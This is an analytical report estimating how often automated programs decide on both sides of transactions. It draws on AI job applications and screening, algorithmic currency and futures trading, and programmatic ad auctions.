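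Some freelancers may have automated part of their job search before language models could write their proposals. In the same records, the site logged no click on the job post, a click only after the application, or less than four seconds of reading for 27% of applications. Galdin and Silbert think these workers probably used software that reads the listings directly. The share was 40% before ChatGPT and 24% afterwards.

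Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring range from 25% to 99%, depending on the question asked. Burleigh cites a 2025 survey in which 99% of hiring managers used AI somewhere in hiring, and *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) has a headline figure nearly as high. Both figures can include uses such as scheduling an interview. In a 2025 Greenhouse survey reported in UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, only 25% of hiring managers used AI to screen applicants. Of the three figures, this is the closest to what a forecaster needs.

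Surveys make AI interviews seem more common than they are by asking whether people have ever had one. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, the 63% is the share of 1,200 US workers who had had at least one. If AI conducted 18% of interviews, someone who had been through five interviews would have a 63% chance of being in that group (1 − 0.82⁵).

### Estimating the joint share

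No source reports how often an agent's application meets an automated rejection, so the estimate has to combine the two sides.

| Broad count, share of online job applications | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program applies without approval of each application | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| A program settles the answer without review | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Matching ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Programs decide on both sides | 0.3% | 4.5% | 29% |

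The middle figure for applicants is below the Irish 19% because some of those agents probably ask the applicant before applying, and the 19% may cover only young people. The middle figure for employers is slightly above the 25% from 2025 because adoption has probably grown and the employers with the most applications have the most reason to automate. The high figure is based on a literal reading of the summary of The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), which attributes the "vast majority" of rejections to AI filtering.

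The matching ratio is probably above 1. Agents can apply most easily through standard online forms, and employers that use them are also likely to have screening software. An employer that receives a thousand automated applications for a vacancy also has a strong reason to filter them. The ratio would be below 1 if employers that filter heavily also blocked agents. In the high case, the ratio can't exceed 1.25 because programs decide for 80% of employers.

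The narrow count is lower because many résumé filters only match keywords. If general AI models produced two-thirds of the automated applications and a third of the automated answers (both fractions are guesses), and the two were independent, the middle estimate would fall from 4.5% to 1%.

Hiring is also a small part of any count of all economic decisions. The United States had 7.08 million job openings in August 2026, according to Burleigh. Even if each attracted 254 applicants, which is probably far too many for an average job, that would be 1.8 billion applications. Stripe alone handled about a third as many payments in four days.

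### Do AI screeners favour AI-written applications?

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were common. They removed the opening summary from each, had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and then asked a model to choose the stronger of two summaries of the same person. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and complexity, they found a "self-preference" of 67% to 82% among the larger models. This is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own about 91% of the time. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges preferred the human-written one.

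The advantage was much smaller in a simulated shortlist. Each run entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with the screening model's own, and the model chose four of the ten résumés. Across 24 occupations, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list. The effect should be smaller still among real applicants, whose qualifications differ far more than those in two versions of one résumé. Employers can also reduce the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered its bias from 82% to 61%, and adding the votes of two small models cut it to 30%.

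There is only weak evidence that applicants should find out which model an employer uses. In Xu and colleagues' own data, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *AI–AI bias*, where models chose between products, academic papers and films that either a person or a model had described. Models favoured the AI-described items more often than human judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of those choices, in which the same five models wrote and judged. GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model judged, but 36% of the time with people. However, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general taste and the text's general appeal would predict, and the 95% interval of −0.8 to 4.6 points includes zero.

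Better writing may explain part of the shared preference. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, human judges also chose GPT-4's paper abstracts about 60% of the time. But they preferred the human-written product descriptions, so quality is a less convincing explanation there. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

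This bias matters for a forecast mostly because of its effect on applicants. If screening models favour AI-written text, people who write their own applications have a reason to use AI instead. The bias doesn't directly raise the joint share in hiring, because a rejection counts towards that share as much as an interview does.

### AI interviews with human decisions

An AI can conduct a job interview without making the hiring decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire.

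Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, which gathered more information relevant to the hiring decision. The results come from one recruitment firm and one type of job, so they may not apply to, say, senior engineers.

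None of these interviews would count as a decision made by a program, but they show how programs might come to make the decision. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by people. An employer that wants to save that time could let software score the interviews. Candidates may not object much to the interview itself, since nearly four in five of those with a choice picked the AI. But in Greenhouse's US survey, 38% said they had walked away from a job because of an AI interview.

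### How each side drives the other

An application is worth sending if

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that it leads to a job, *V* is what the job is worth to the applicant compared with continuing to search, and *c* is the cost of applying. Suppose *V* is $5,000 and half an hour of careful writing costs $10. At one hire per 291 applications, an average application is worth about $17, so writing it by hand pays. If cheap tools push the odds to one in 1,000, it is worth only $5. Careful writing no longer pays, but an agent that applies for five cents still does. Other people's automation can therefore push an applicant to automate even if she would rather not.

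Employers face similar pressure. At two minutes each, 254 applications take more than eight hours to read. If employers filter them with software instead, applicants have less reason to write for a human reader and more reason to apply everywhere. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, said in Fortune that a tool that applies everywhere for them costs about $20.

Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job post. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After AI writing spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Applications per post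 rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by 55%.

In a simulated market where proposals carry no information about ability, the top fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs and the bottom fifth won 14% more. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, not from observed changes in who got hired.

AI is not the only cause of the increase in applications. Ashby's figure of 291 applications per hire is nearly three times the level of early 2021, but LinkedIn reports only 30% more applications than before the pandemic. Part of the difference may come from weak hiring, which raises the number of applications per hire even if nobody changes how they apply. A forecaster who extrapolated the Ashby trend as a measure of automation would therefore be partly projecting changes in the job market.

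A fee or a limit on applications could end the loop. At $1 per application, someone who sends 45 a month, the average that Burleigh cites for May 2025, would pay $45, and someone who sends a thousand overnight would pay $1,000. But the fee would also charge people who have no income. A limit of 50 applications a month would stop mass applications without charging anyone, but only if applicants couldn't open extra accounts. Either measure would reduce the agents' share, because agents send the applications least worth paying for.

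Employers have so far preferred to add tests. In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 57% had added another human interview and 52% were using AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Greenhouse sells hiring software, so it benefits if employers conclude that human interviews aren't enough. But if 97% of applications never reach a conversation, as it reports, extra interviews affect only the other 3%. In-person tests could therefore give humans a larger role in hiring decisions while barely changing the joint share by number.

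### Mobley v. Workday

A legal challenge could change the employer-side share faster than the technology does. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

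In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated. The case could also give forecasters evidence of how often employers looked at applications that the software had scored poorly, which would directly inform estimates of the employer-side share.

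If software companies become liable for rejections, they may require a person to confirm each one. Greenhouse already recommends that a recruiter review the scores from AI interviews before any candidate advances or is rejected. Requiring confirmation for every application would reduce the joint share to zero, because a required confirmation counts as human approval. But at ten seconds each, a recruiter could confirm 254 answers in 42 minutes, probably without changing many of them. Forecast questions about hiring should therefore also cover how often reviewers overrule the software.

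### Claims, loans and admissions

Forecasters would need the same two shares for insurance claims, loans and university places, but hiring data is a poor basis for estimating them. AI makes applications so easy to write that a job seeker can apply for a thousand jobs, whereas a genuine insurance claim requires a loss or a treatment. In insurance, automation is more likely to multiply appeals than claims. If an insurer's program refuses a claim, the patient's agent appeals and the program refuses again, the exchange should count as one decision because only the second refusal is final.

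## What the history of algorithmic trading shows

Some financial exchanges record whether a person or a program entered each order, so researchers can directly measure the share of trades between programs. For shopping, procurement and hiring, they have to infer that share from separate figures for each side. On the main electronic platform for trading euros against dollars, programs took part in almost no trades in 2003, but by 2017 they were on both sides of roughly 60% of the volume. Most were specialised trading programs, so this history is evidence about the broad count.

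### How programs come to trade with each other

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The trader who posts an offer is called the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker. A market maker posts offers to both buy and sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. An execution algorithm splits an investor's large order into many small ones so that it moves the price less. High-frequency trading firms run very fast programs that trade constantly and rarely hold anything for long.

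Suppose a person at a pension fund decides to buy €200 million. The fund's execution algorithm splits the order into 200 purchases of €1 million each, many of them from high-frequency firms' programs. Programs choose the time and price of each trade. *BIS reveals prevalence of FX execution algorithms*, from FX Algo News, explains that banks generally settle such an order as a single ticket, regardless of how many trades it took. The programs' share of the number of transactions therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts trades or tickets.

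### Currency trading from 2003 to 2007

In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues studied minute-by-minute records from EBS, a platform on which banks trade currencies. EBS began allowing trading programs in 2003. By the end of 2007, trades with a program on at least one side made up nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen volume and about 80% of euro-yen volume.

Programs traded with each other much less often than one might infer from those figures. The table uses the study's averages for September to November 2007 and treats makers and takers as the two sides of the market.

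| Currency pair | Program was the maker | Program was the taker | Both, if random | Both, observed | Matching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-dollar | 30.8% | 31.4% | 9.7% | 8.3% | 0.86 |
| Dollar-yen | 31.7% | 35.4% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 0.94 |
| Euro-yen | 41.7% | 59.6% | 24.9% | 22.3% | 0.90 |

Chaboud and colleagues used a slightly different test of whether people and programs trade with each other at random. In euro-dollar trading, people accepted other people's offers about 2.0 times as often as programs' offers, while programs accepted people's offers 2.8 times as often as other programs' offers. The two ratios would be equal if trading partners met at random, but the programs' ratio was higher on all 498 days in the 2006–2007 sample.

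The likely reason is that the programs were trying to do the same thing. Two programs that both want to buy euros can't trade with each other. A popular early strategy was triangular arbitrage, in which a program buys euros with dollars, yen with euros and dollars with yen when the three exchange rates are briefly inconsistent. In a later version of the study, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2013) warn that the data can't prove this explanation, because people who all traded alike could produce the same pattern.

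This reason for a low ratio doesn't apply to shopping, where one agent is buying and the other is selling. The effect was also small. A forecaster who assumed that traders met at random would have overstated the joint share by 6% to 16%.

### From one side to both

Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes (2020), in *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market*, followed the same platform from 2008 to 2017. Trades between two people fell from over 40% of euro-dollar volume to under 5%. By 2017, people were the takers in about 15% of the volume and the makers in about 25%, which implies that programs traded with other programs in 60% to 65% of it. The matching ratio was then between 0.94 and 1.02.

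The share of euro-dollar trading with a program on at least one side rose from 5% to 50% in about three years, reaching 50% in 2007. The share with programs on both sides passed 5% at about the end of 2006. If it rose steadily after 2007, it reached 50% in about 2015, so the same rise took eight or nine years.

Much of that difference follows from arithmetic. If programs make up a fraction *p* of traders on each side and traders meet at random, programs are on at least one side of 1 − (1 − *p*)² of trades and on both sides of *p*². The first share reaches 50% when *p* is 29%, and the second when *p* is 71%. Programs can therefore be involved in most trades even when only 9% of trades are between two programs.

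Growth in algorithms' share of trading on EBS seems to have slowed since 2017. By 2022, algorithms run by banks and by other firms each handled just over 40% of the platform's volume, according to *Aligning FX algo trading outcomes with customer expectations* (Tavendale, 2023). Their combined share, a little over 80%, was about the same as algorithms' share of euro-dollar trading in 2017, although the 2022 figure may cover more currencies. If buyers and sellers were matched at random, algorithms would be on both sides of about two-thirds of the volume.

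More recent figures mostly don't measure automation. FX Markets' *Bank vs non-bank* reports that banks made up about 60% of those supplying prices on EBS in June 2026 and other firms 40%, but banks use algorithms too, so this split doesn't show how much trading is automated. EBS is also a small part of the whole market. *The foreign exchange market*, a 2023 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, puts daily spot trading at over $2 trillion and reports that the main platforms for trading between dealers now handle only a small fraction of it.

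### Futures contracts

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) uses transaction records from CME, a large US exchange group, to classify each trade as automated or manual. Haynes and Roberts work for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. They found that automated trading's share of volume across all contracts rose from about 65% in the two years to October 2016 to about 70% in the next two.

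| Contract | Programs on both sides, 2014–16 | Both sides, 2016–18 | One side, 2016–18 | Neither side, 2016–18 | Matching ratio, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 77.7% | 80.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 1.01 |
| S&P 500 (E-mini) | 50.6% | 55.3% | 35.1% | 8.9% | 1.03 |
| Silver | 36.0% | 51.5% | 31.2% | 14.7% | 1.11 |
| Crude oil | 38.1% | 49.9% | 39.0% | 9.0% | 1.01 |
| Live cattle | 22.1% | 37.0% | 46.7% | 16.0% | 1.01 |
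| Corn | 23.1% | 29.0% | 46.9% | 20.4% | 1.01 |

The matching ratios, which cover electronic trades only, lie between 0.98 and 1.06 for 18 of the 19 contracts that Haynes and Roberts list. Silver is the exception, at 1.11. Programs handle about 81% of ordinary silver trades but only about 20% of spread trades, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related one. Among ordinary trades alone, the ratio is 1.00. The overall silver ratio is higher because programs were concentrated in ordinary trades, not because of any tendency to match with each other.

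A forecaster could make the same mistake with shopping. If agents buy mostly electronics, and electronics shops are also the first to use AI agents, the ratio for all retail will be above 1 even if agents and shops meet at random within each category. Estimating the ratio separately for each category removes most of the problem.

The share of trading with programs on both sides can also fall. In the Nasdaq 100 contract, it fell from 60.1% to 54.4% while total volume rose by almost a third.

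### US shares and the slower markets

Programs began trading US shares in the 1990s, about a decade before EBS admitted them, and high-frequency firms grew rapidly from the mid-2000s. By common estimates, those firms now account for about half of share volume in the US and between a quarter and two-fifths in Europe. Programs as a whole must account for more, because these estimates leave out the execution algorithms that pension funds and other investors use. No continuous public record since the 1990s covers both sides of trades, so the first US entry in the table below is a rough guess.

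| Market | At least one side, from 5% to 50% | Both sides, from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-dollar on EBS | About 3 years, to 2007 | 8 or 9 years, to about 2015 |
| US shares | Perhaps 10 years, to the mid-2000s | Unknown |
| Corn futures | Unknown, but already 68% in 2014–16 | 29% in 2016–18 |
| Dairy futures | About 41% in 2016–18 | About 5% in 2016–18 |
| Coal and electricity futures on CME | About 0% in 2016–18 | About 0% in 2016–18 |

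The dairy figures assume that buyers and sellers meet at random, because Haynes and Roberts give only programs' overall share, 22.9%. Nearly all coal and electricity volume traded outside the electronic system. In these data, that means it traded in traditional pits or in block trades, which are large deals that two parties negotiate directly.

Bonds have no comparable figures for trades with programs on both sides. High-frequency firms compete with dealers to post prices for US Treasury securities (Fleming, Nguyen and Ruela, 2019, *Tick Size, Competition for Liquidity Provision, and Price Discovery*), so programs are well established on at least one side. Corporate bond trading has been slower to automate. One company may have dozens of bonds with different terms, many of which don't trade on a given day, and investors often ask several dealers for a price instead of using an order book.

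### Why programs spread quickly

**Identical products.** One euro is as good as another, so a program needs to compare only price and quantity.

Since the 1990s, banks, investors and exchanges have used a shared message standard, the Financial Information eXchange protocol (FIX), which gives each part of an order, such as the product, quantity and price, a numbered field. A firm that has written software for one trading partner can reuse most of it for the next. But Ralf Donner of Goldman Sachs told Tavendale that his team still sometimes has to translate a client's settings into the bank's FIX messages.

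The evidence that smaller price steps speed up automation is mixed. Ye, a finance professor, noted in comments to the US securities regulator that the minimum price step on the New York Stock Exchange fell from an eighth of a dollar to one cent. Smaller steps give a program more chances to improve slightly on a rival's price. When the currency-trading platform EBS cut its step to a tenth of its previous size in 2011, high-frequency firms' share of taking (accepting posted prices) rose, while their share of making (posting prices) stayed fairly constant. But in US shares, these firms have done best in low-priced stocks, where one cent is a large step relative to the price. Traders there can't easily offer a better price, so they compete to be first in the queue.

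Since 2007, a US rule has generally required trading venues to prevent trades at a worse price than another venue displays. The rule protects only offers that a computer can reach automatically, which gave exchanges a strong reason to automate.

**Gains from being faster.** A stale price is worth money to whoever notices it first, and a person can't react in a few milliseconds.

| Cause | Shopping | Procurement | Screening |
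|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products | Many branded goods, though delivery and returns differ | Freight, packaging and other standard supplies | No |
| Shared message standard | Several protocols, but most agents use shop pages | EDI | No, application forms differ |
| Small price steps | Yes, but most shops don't take offers | Yes, where suppliers bid | Usually no price to change |
| Best-price rules | No | Mainly in public tenders | No |
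| Gains from speed | Tickets and other scarce goods | Urgent freight | Some, if employers stop reading early |

Spot freight, where suppliers' pricing programs already bid on Keelvar's platform, is the closest match. Ordinary shopping has only some of these features, and screening has almost none.

The futures data suggest that common standards and rules aren't enough to make automated trading widespread. Yen and dairy contracts trade on the same exchange group, but programs handled 88.6% of the volume in yen contracts and only 22.9% in dairy contracts. Dairy contracts trade far less, which leaves less profit to cover the cost of writing and running a program. AI agents may reduce this problem, because one general agent can buy thousands of different products without new software for each.

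Permission also affected how fast algorithmic trading grew. EBS let in hedge funds and similar firms on condition that they trade by computer, and by 2007 these newcomers produced about half of the algorithmic volume. Much of the early growth therefore came from traders who had no manual option, so it doesn't show how quickly people gave up trading by hand. Shops that block AI agents are like EBS before 2003, when it didn't allow algorithmic trading, except that each shop decides for itself.

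### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, with markets already nervous, an investment firm used an execution algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. According to US regulators' joint report, the firm set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Prices fell steeply until the exchange's safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, then began to recover. Meanwhile, some individual shares traded for as little as a cent.

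According to a summary by Chaboud and colleagues, Kirilenko, Kyle and co-authors concluded that high-frequency firms contributed to the crash by pulling out of the market as conditions worsened, but didn't trigger it.

Within weeks, US exchanges began pausing trading in a share whose price moved 10% in five minutes, and they later replaced these pauses with moving price limits. The securities regulator also required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. Futures regulation moved more slowly. In 2015 the CFTC proposed risk controls on automated trading, partly in response to several market disruptions, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015). The plan would have covered trading firms, brokers and exchanges, but the agency withdrew it in 2020.

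None of this visibly stopped adoption. In S&P 500 futures, the contract at the centre of the crash, programs were on both sides of more than half the volume in 2014–16. The average share was higher over the next two years, although it fell during that period, long after the crash. The data for this contract start in 2012, so they can't rule out a short pause after the crash.

EBS had a smaller scare on August 16, 2007, when the dollar twice fell sharply against the yen while programs as a group were selling dollars heavily, mostly to people. Programs still took part in an average of 57% of dollar-yen trading that autumn, compared with 42% over 2006 and 2007 as a whole. To protect slower traders, EBS in 2009 required offers to stand for at least a quarter of a second, and in 2014 added a delay of a few milliseconds to incoming orders. Trades between people kept declining as a share of the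 total.

These cases are good evidence that professionals keep using trading programs after an accident when the programs make money and the exchange can limit the damage. They are weaker evidence that shoppers would keep using agents after a mistake. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash, but a shopper whose agent books the wrong flight may not be able to cancel it, and she can easily go back to booking flights herself.

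### The case for and against a base rate

This history is useful mainly because its data are good. The trades involved real money, and records identify both sides of each trade over many years, in markets that automated at very different speeds. The data also provide a measured starting value for the matching ratio, which is close to 1 where an exchange pairs traders without regard to who they are.

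That value holds only under blind matching, as on EBS, which treated people and programs alike and let traders learn whom they had dealt with only after the trade. Shops can turn agents away, and companies choose which suppliers to connect to through EDI, so the ratio in procurement may be nearer 3.

The speed of adoption is harder to apply to AI agents, partly because a few firms can change a financial market. In 2016–18, programs run by about 420 large accounts produced 53% of the volume in S&P 500 futures. The other 116,000 or so accounts still did slightly more than half of their trading by hand. Shopping agents need millions of willing users, although one popular assistant can gain them quickly.

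Second, traders can resell what they buy. About 65% of large traders' volume in the same contract came from programs whose purchases and sales cancelled out within a minute. Shoppers don't resell their purchases this quickly, so retail agents can't raise their share in this way. Programs also increased the total amount of trading. Daily currency turnover grew 20% between 2007 and 2010, to $4 trillion, and *The $4 trillion question* (King and Rime, 2010) describes algorithmic trading as instrumental in that growth. Retail agents might also add new purchases, but household budgets limit the total value they can add.

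Third, the best-known cases are the successes. A forecaster who uses euro-dollar trading as the reference class will expect programs to be on both sides of half of all deals about twelve years after they enter a market, while one who uses dairy or electricity futures will expect a share of 5% or zero.

Online retail also differs from EBS in that its checkouts already accept nearly all orders automatically, whereas programs entered EBS as makers and takers at about the same time. On the broad count, which includes these checkouts, the long delay between automating one side and automating both therefore doesn't apply to online shopping. On the narrow count, both sides are starting from near zero, as they did on EBS.

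The euro-dollar record is a reasonable base rate for spot freight and other standard goods that programs already buy through competitive bidding. For ordinary shopping, taking twelve years to reach half of all deals is better treated as the fast end of the range, and the futures contracts that automated more slowly deserve at least as much weight. The record helps little with timing for hiring, because each applicant is different and employers have no common price to compare.

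## What the history of programmatic advertising shows

Programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells advertising space, spread faster than algorithmic trading did on EBS. Automated auctions for online ads reached large volumes around 2010. By 2015, about half of US spending on display ads (banners, videos and other online ads outside search results) went through automated systems, and the share is now about 90%. The 90% figure includes deals in which people negotiated the price, so it overstates how much advertising programs buy from other programs.

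### One ad, sold while a page loads

Suppose someone opens a news article with space for one ad. The usual automated auction, called real-time bidding, has four steps:

1. The news site's selling software, known as a supply-side platform, sends a bid request to an ad exchange. The request describes the page, the reader's device and location, and the minimum price.
2. The exchange forwards the request to demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers.
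3. Each of these platforms estimates what the ad would be worth to its advertisers, then bids or declines.
4. The exchange picks the winning bid, and the ad appears.

The auction happens before the page finishes loading. Google's exchange waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for bids and discards any that arrive later, according to PPC Land's *Real-time bidding*.

A simple way for the buyer's program to value the space is

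value = profit on a sale × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a sale.

If a shoe shop makes $80 on a sale, 0.2% of readers click its ad and 5% of those who click buy, showing the ad once is worth $80 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.8 cents, or $8 per thousand. If a reader left the same shoes in a basket yesterday and has a 20% chance of buying after a click, the value rises to 3.2 cents. These numbers are invented, but $8 per thousand is realistic. Two groups of large advertisers paid averages of $6.55 and $7.90 per thousand ads in the second quarter of 2026 (Association of National Advertisers, 2026).

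The best bid also depends on the auction's rules. Until 2018 or 2019, most display exchanges charged the winner slightly more than the runner-up's bid, so the shop's program could safely bid the full 0.8 cents. Winners now pay what they bid, so programs bid less than the ad is worth. If a bid of 0.7 cents would win 80% of the time and a bid of 0.6 cents would win half the time, the lower bid is better because its expected gain is 0.1 cents instead of 0.08.

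In programmatic ad auctions, people set the budget and the minimum price, but nobody approves a particular ad. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) treats each demand-side platform as an agent that pursues its own reward within a budget, although these platforms aren't general-purpose AI agents. The auctions are therefore agent-to-agent only under the broad count.

### From a quarter of spending to nine-tenths

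The early figures below come from two eMarketer publications, *Digital Display Roundup* (March 2015) and *More Than Two-Thirds of US Digital Display Ad Spending Is Bought Programmatically* (2016). The later figures come from revenue totals in the *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body.

| Year | Programmatic share of US spending | Measured against |
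|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24% | Display ads (eMarketer) |
| 2014 | 45% | Display ads (eMarketer) |
| 2015 | 55%, forecast | Display ads (eMarketer) |
| 2016 | 67%, forecast | Display ads (eMarketer) |
| 2021 | 89% | All online ads except search (IAB) |
| 2022 | 87% | All online ads except search (IAB) |
| 2023 | 84% | All online ads except search (IAB) |
| 2024 | 87% | All online ads except search (IAB) |
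| 2025 | 90% | All online ads except search (IAB) |

The two series aren't strictly comparable, but other estimates are similar. IAB's *U.S. Programmatic Ad Revenues Totaled $10.1 Billion in 2014* (2015) puts the 2014 share of display at 52%, and EMARKETER's *FAQ on programmatic advertising* gives about 92% for 2025. Both definitions are broad. EMARKETER includes any display ad sold or delivered through automation, and IAB includes ads that a customer orders through a publisher's self-service page.

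The table starts in 2013, several years after the first exchanges. eMarketer's growth rate for 2013 implies programmatic spending of about $2 billion in 2012. That was at least 11% of display advertising, unless total display spending fell in 2013.

In a survey of more than 260 executives by Winterberry Group (2013), 85% of advertisers said they used real-time bidding, but programmatic buying of every kind accounted for 24% of display spending that year. Forecasters who hear that most companies use AI agents should expect a similar gap between the share of companies using them and the share of money spent through them.

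### Auctions and negotiated prices

The headline share combines four types of deal, which give programs different amounts of authority.

| Type of deal | Who sets the price | What the buyer's program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open auction | Programs, with any buyer free to bid | Whether to buy each ad, and how much to bid |
| Private marketplace | Programs, with only invited buyers bidding | Whether to buy each ad, and how much to bid |
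| Preferred deal | Usually people, in advance | Whether to buy each ad |
| Programmatic guaranteed | Usually people, who also fix the volume | Nothing that affects the sale |

Like a subscription, a guaranteed deal counts as one decision, even if software delivers millions of ads under it.

In 2014, most programmatic buying went through open auctions. Netimperative reported eMarketer's estimate that they handled $8.14 billion, or about 37% of all display spending. IAB's figures, in which open auctions brought in 70% of programmatic revenue, give 36%. By 2025, according to EMARKETER, more than 91% of programmatic display spending went through private marketplaces and direct deals, which left open auctions with at most about 8% of all display spending. Programmatic's share of display spending had doubled since 2014, while open auctions' share had fallen by more than three-quarters. Open auctions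 still handled more money than in 2014 because the market had grown so much.

Private marketplaces are also auctions, so the share that programs buy from programs is higher than 8%. Real-time bidding, in open auctions and private marketplaces together, was 92% of programmatic spending in 2014, according to eMarketer figures in WARC, or about 41% of display spending. By 2018 it was 42% of programmatic spending, according to EMARKETER's *US Programmatic Digital Display Ad Spending, by Transaction Method, 2018 (billions)* (2018). Even if programmatic was already 92% of display spending that year, auctions were no more than 39%. On these figures, auctions may never have reached half of display spending.

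Social networks make that conclusion less certain. EMARKETER (2026) puts companies such as Meta in a separate category of "walled gardens", where the publisher controls the whole system, including the buying tools. Software may still choose each ad for the advertiser, but the seller runs it. Older breakdowns may have counted such sales as direct deals.

### How many sales a day?

The enormous published counts of bid requests don't measure the number of decisions. PPC Land reports that PubMatic, a supply-side platform, processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day. *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, estimates that the companies it covered sent 491 billion a day about people in the United States and Europe, of which PubMatic sent about 13%, or 64 billion. PPC Land's newer figure is 42 times as large, and growth and other regions are unlikely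 to explain the difference. The two sources probably count different things. For example, one may count a request for each ad space and the other a request for each buyer contacted.

Many requests also end without a sale, and sellers often offer the same space through several exchanges. StackAdapt, which buys ads, and Index Exchange cut their requests by 71% by auctioning whole ad breaks in streaming video instead of separate slots. If each request counted as a decision, their number of decisions would have fallen by 71% even though no ads were removed.

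Dividing spending by price gives a better estimate of how many ads are sold at auction each day. Programmatic revenue in the United States was $162.4 billion in 2025. If auctions still account for 42% of it, as in 2018, they sell about $68 billion of ads a year. At $7 per thousand ads, that is about 27 billion ads a day. An earlier ANA study covered 35.5 billion ads that cost $123 million, or about $3.46 per thousand. At that price, auctions would sell about 54 billion ads a day.

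If 340 million Americans each made five other economic decisions a day (an invented figure), they would make 1.7 billion in total, and ad auctions would account for 94% to 97% of all decisions by number. By value, their $68 billion is only about 0.5% of the $14.4 trillion of goods that US manufacturers and wholesalers sell in a year. A forecast of AI agents' share of the number of decisions across the whole economy is therefore almost uninformative unless the forecaster also gives the share without advertising.

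### Waste, fraud and continued growth

Advertisers lose much of the money they spend on programmatic ads. In the 2023 ANA study of 21 marketers' spending on the open web, only 36 cents of each dollar bought an ad that met the study's standards. Platform fees and other transaction costs took 29 cents. The other 35 cents went to ads that nobody could see, ads that software could not measure, fake traffic, and "made for advertising" pages, which publishers fill with cheap content mainly to collect ad revenue.

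ANA's later benchmarks show slow, uneven improvement. The share of spending that bought qualifying ads was 41% in early 2025, according to HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*. It fell to 37% the next quarter, then reached 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The newer benchmarks include internet television, which was 41.6% of tracked spending by then, so part of the gain since 2023 may reflect a change in the mix of ads.

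Only part of the remaining 54.9% was waste. Transaction costs were 27.2% of spending in that quarter, and some of that money paid for useful work. Another 10.1% went to ads that readers had no chance to see. Most of the rest went to ads that the tools could not measure, and people may have seen many of those.

Estimates of fraud differ widely. ANA found that fake traffic took 0.1% of spending in the second quarter of 2026, while EMARKETER cites a Spider Labs projection of $41.4 billion in worldwide losses for 2025. The ANA figure covers advertisers who monitor their purchases closely, and it includes only the fraud their tools detect. Made-for-advertising pages took 0.5% of tracked spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*. But EMARKETER also cites a Pixalate estimate that such publishers received $770 million in a single quarter of that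 year, so these pages persist in the wider market.

Little evidence suggests that these losses slowed adoption for long. Programmatic revenue grew only 4% in 2023, the year of ANA's first study, but programmatic's share had already begun to fall in 2022. Growth recovered to 18% in 2024 and 20.5% in 2025, even though a US court ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and publishers' ad software.

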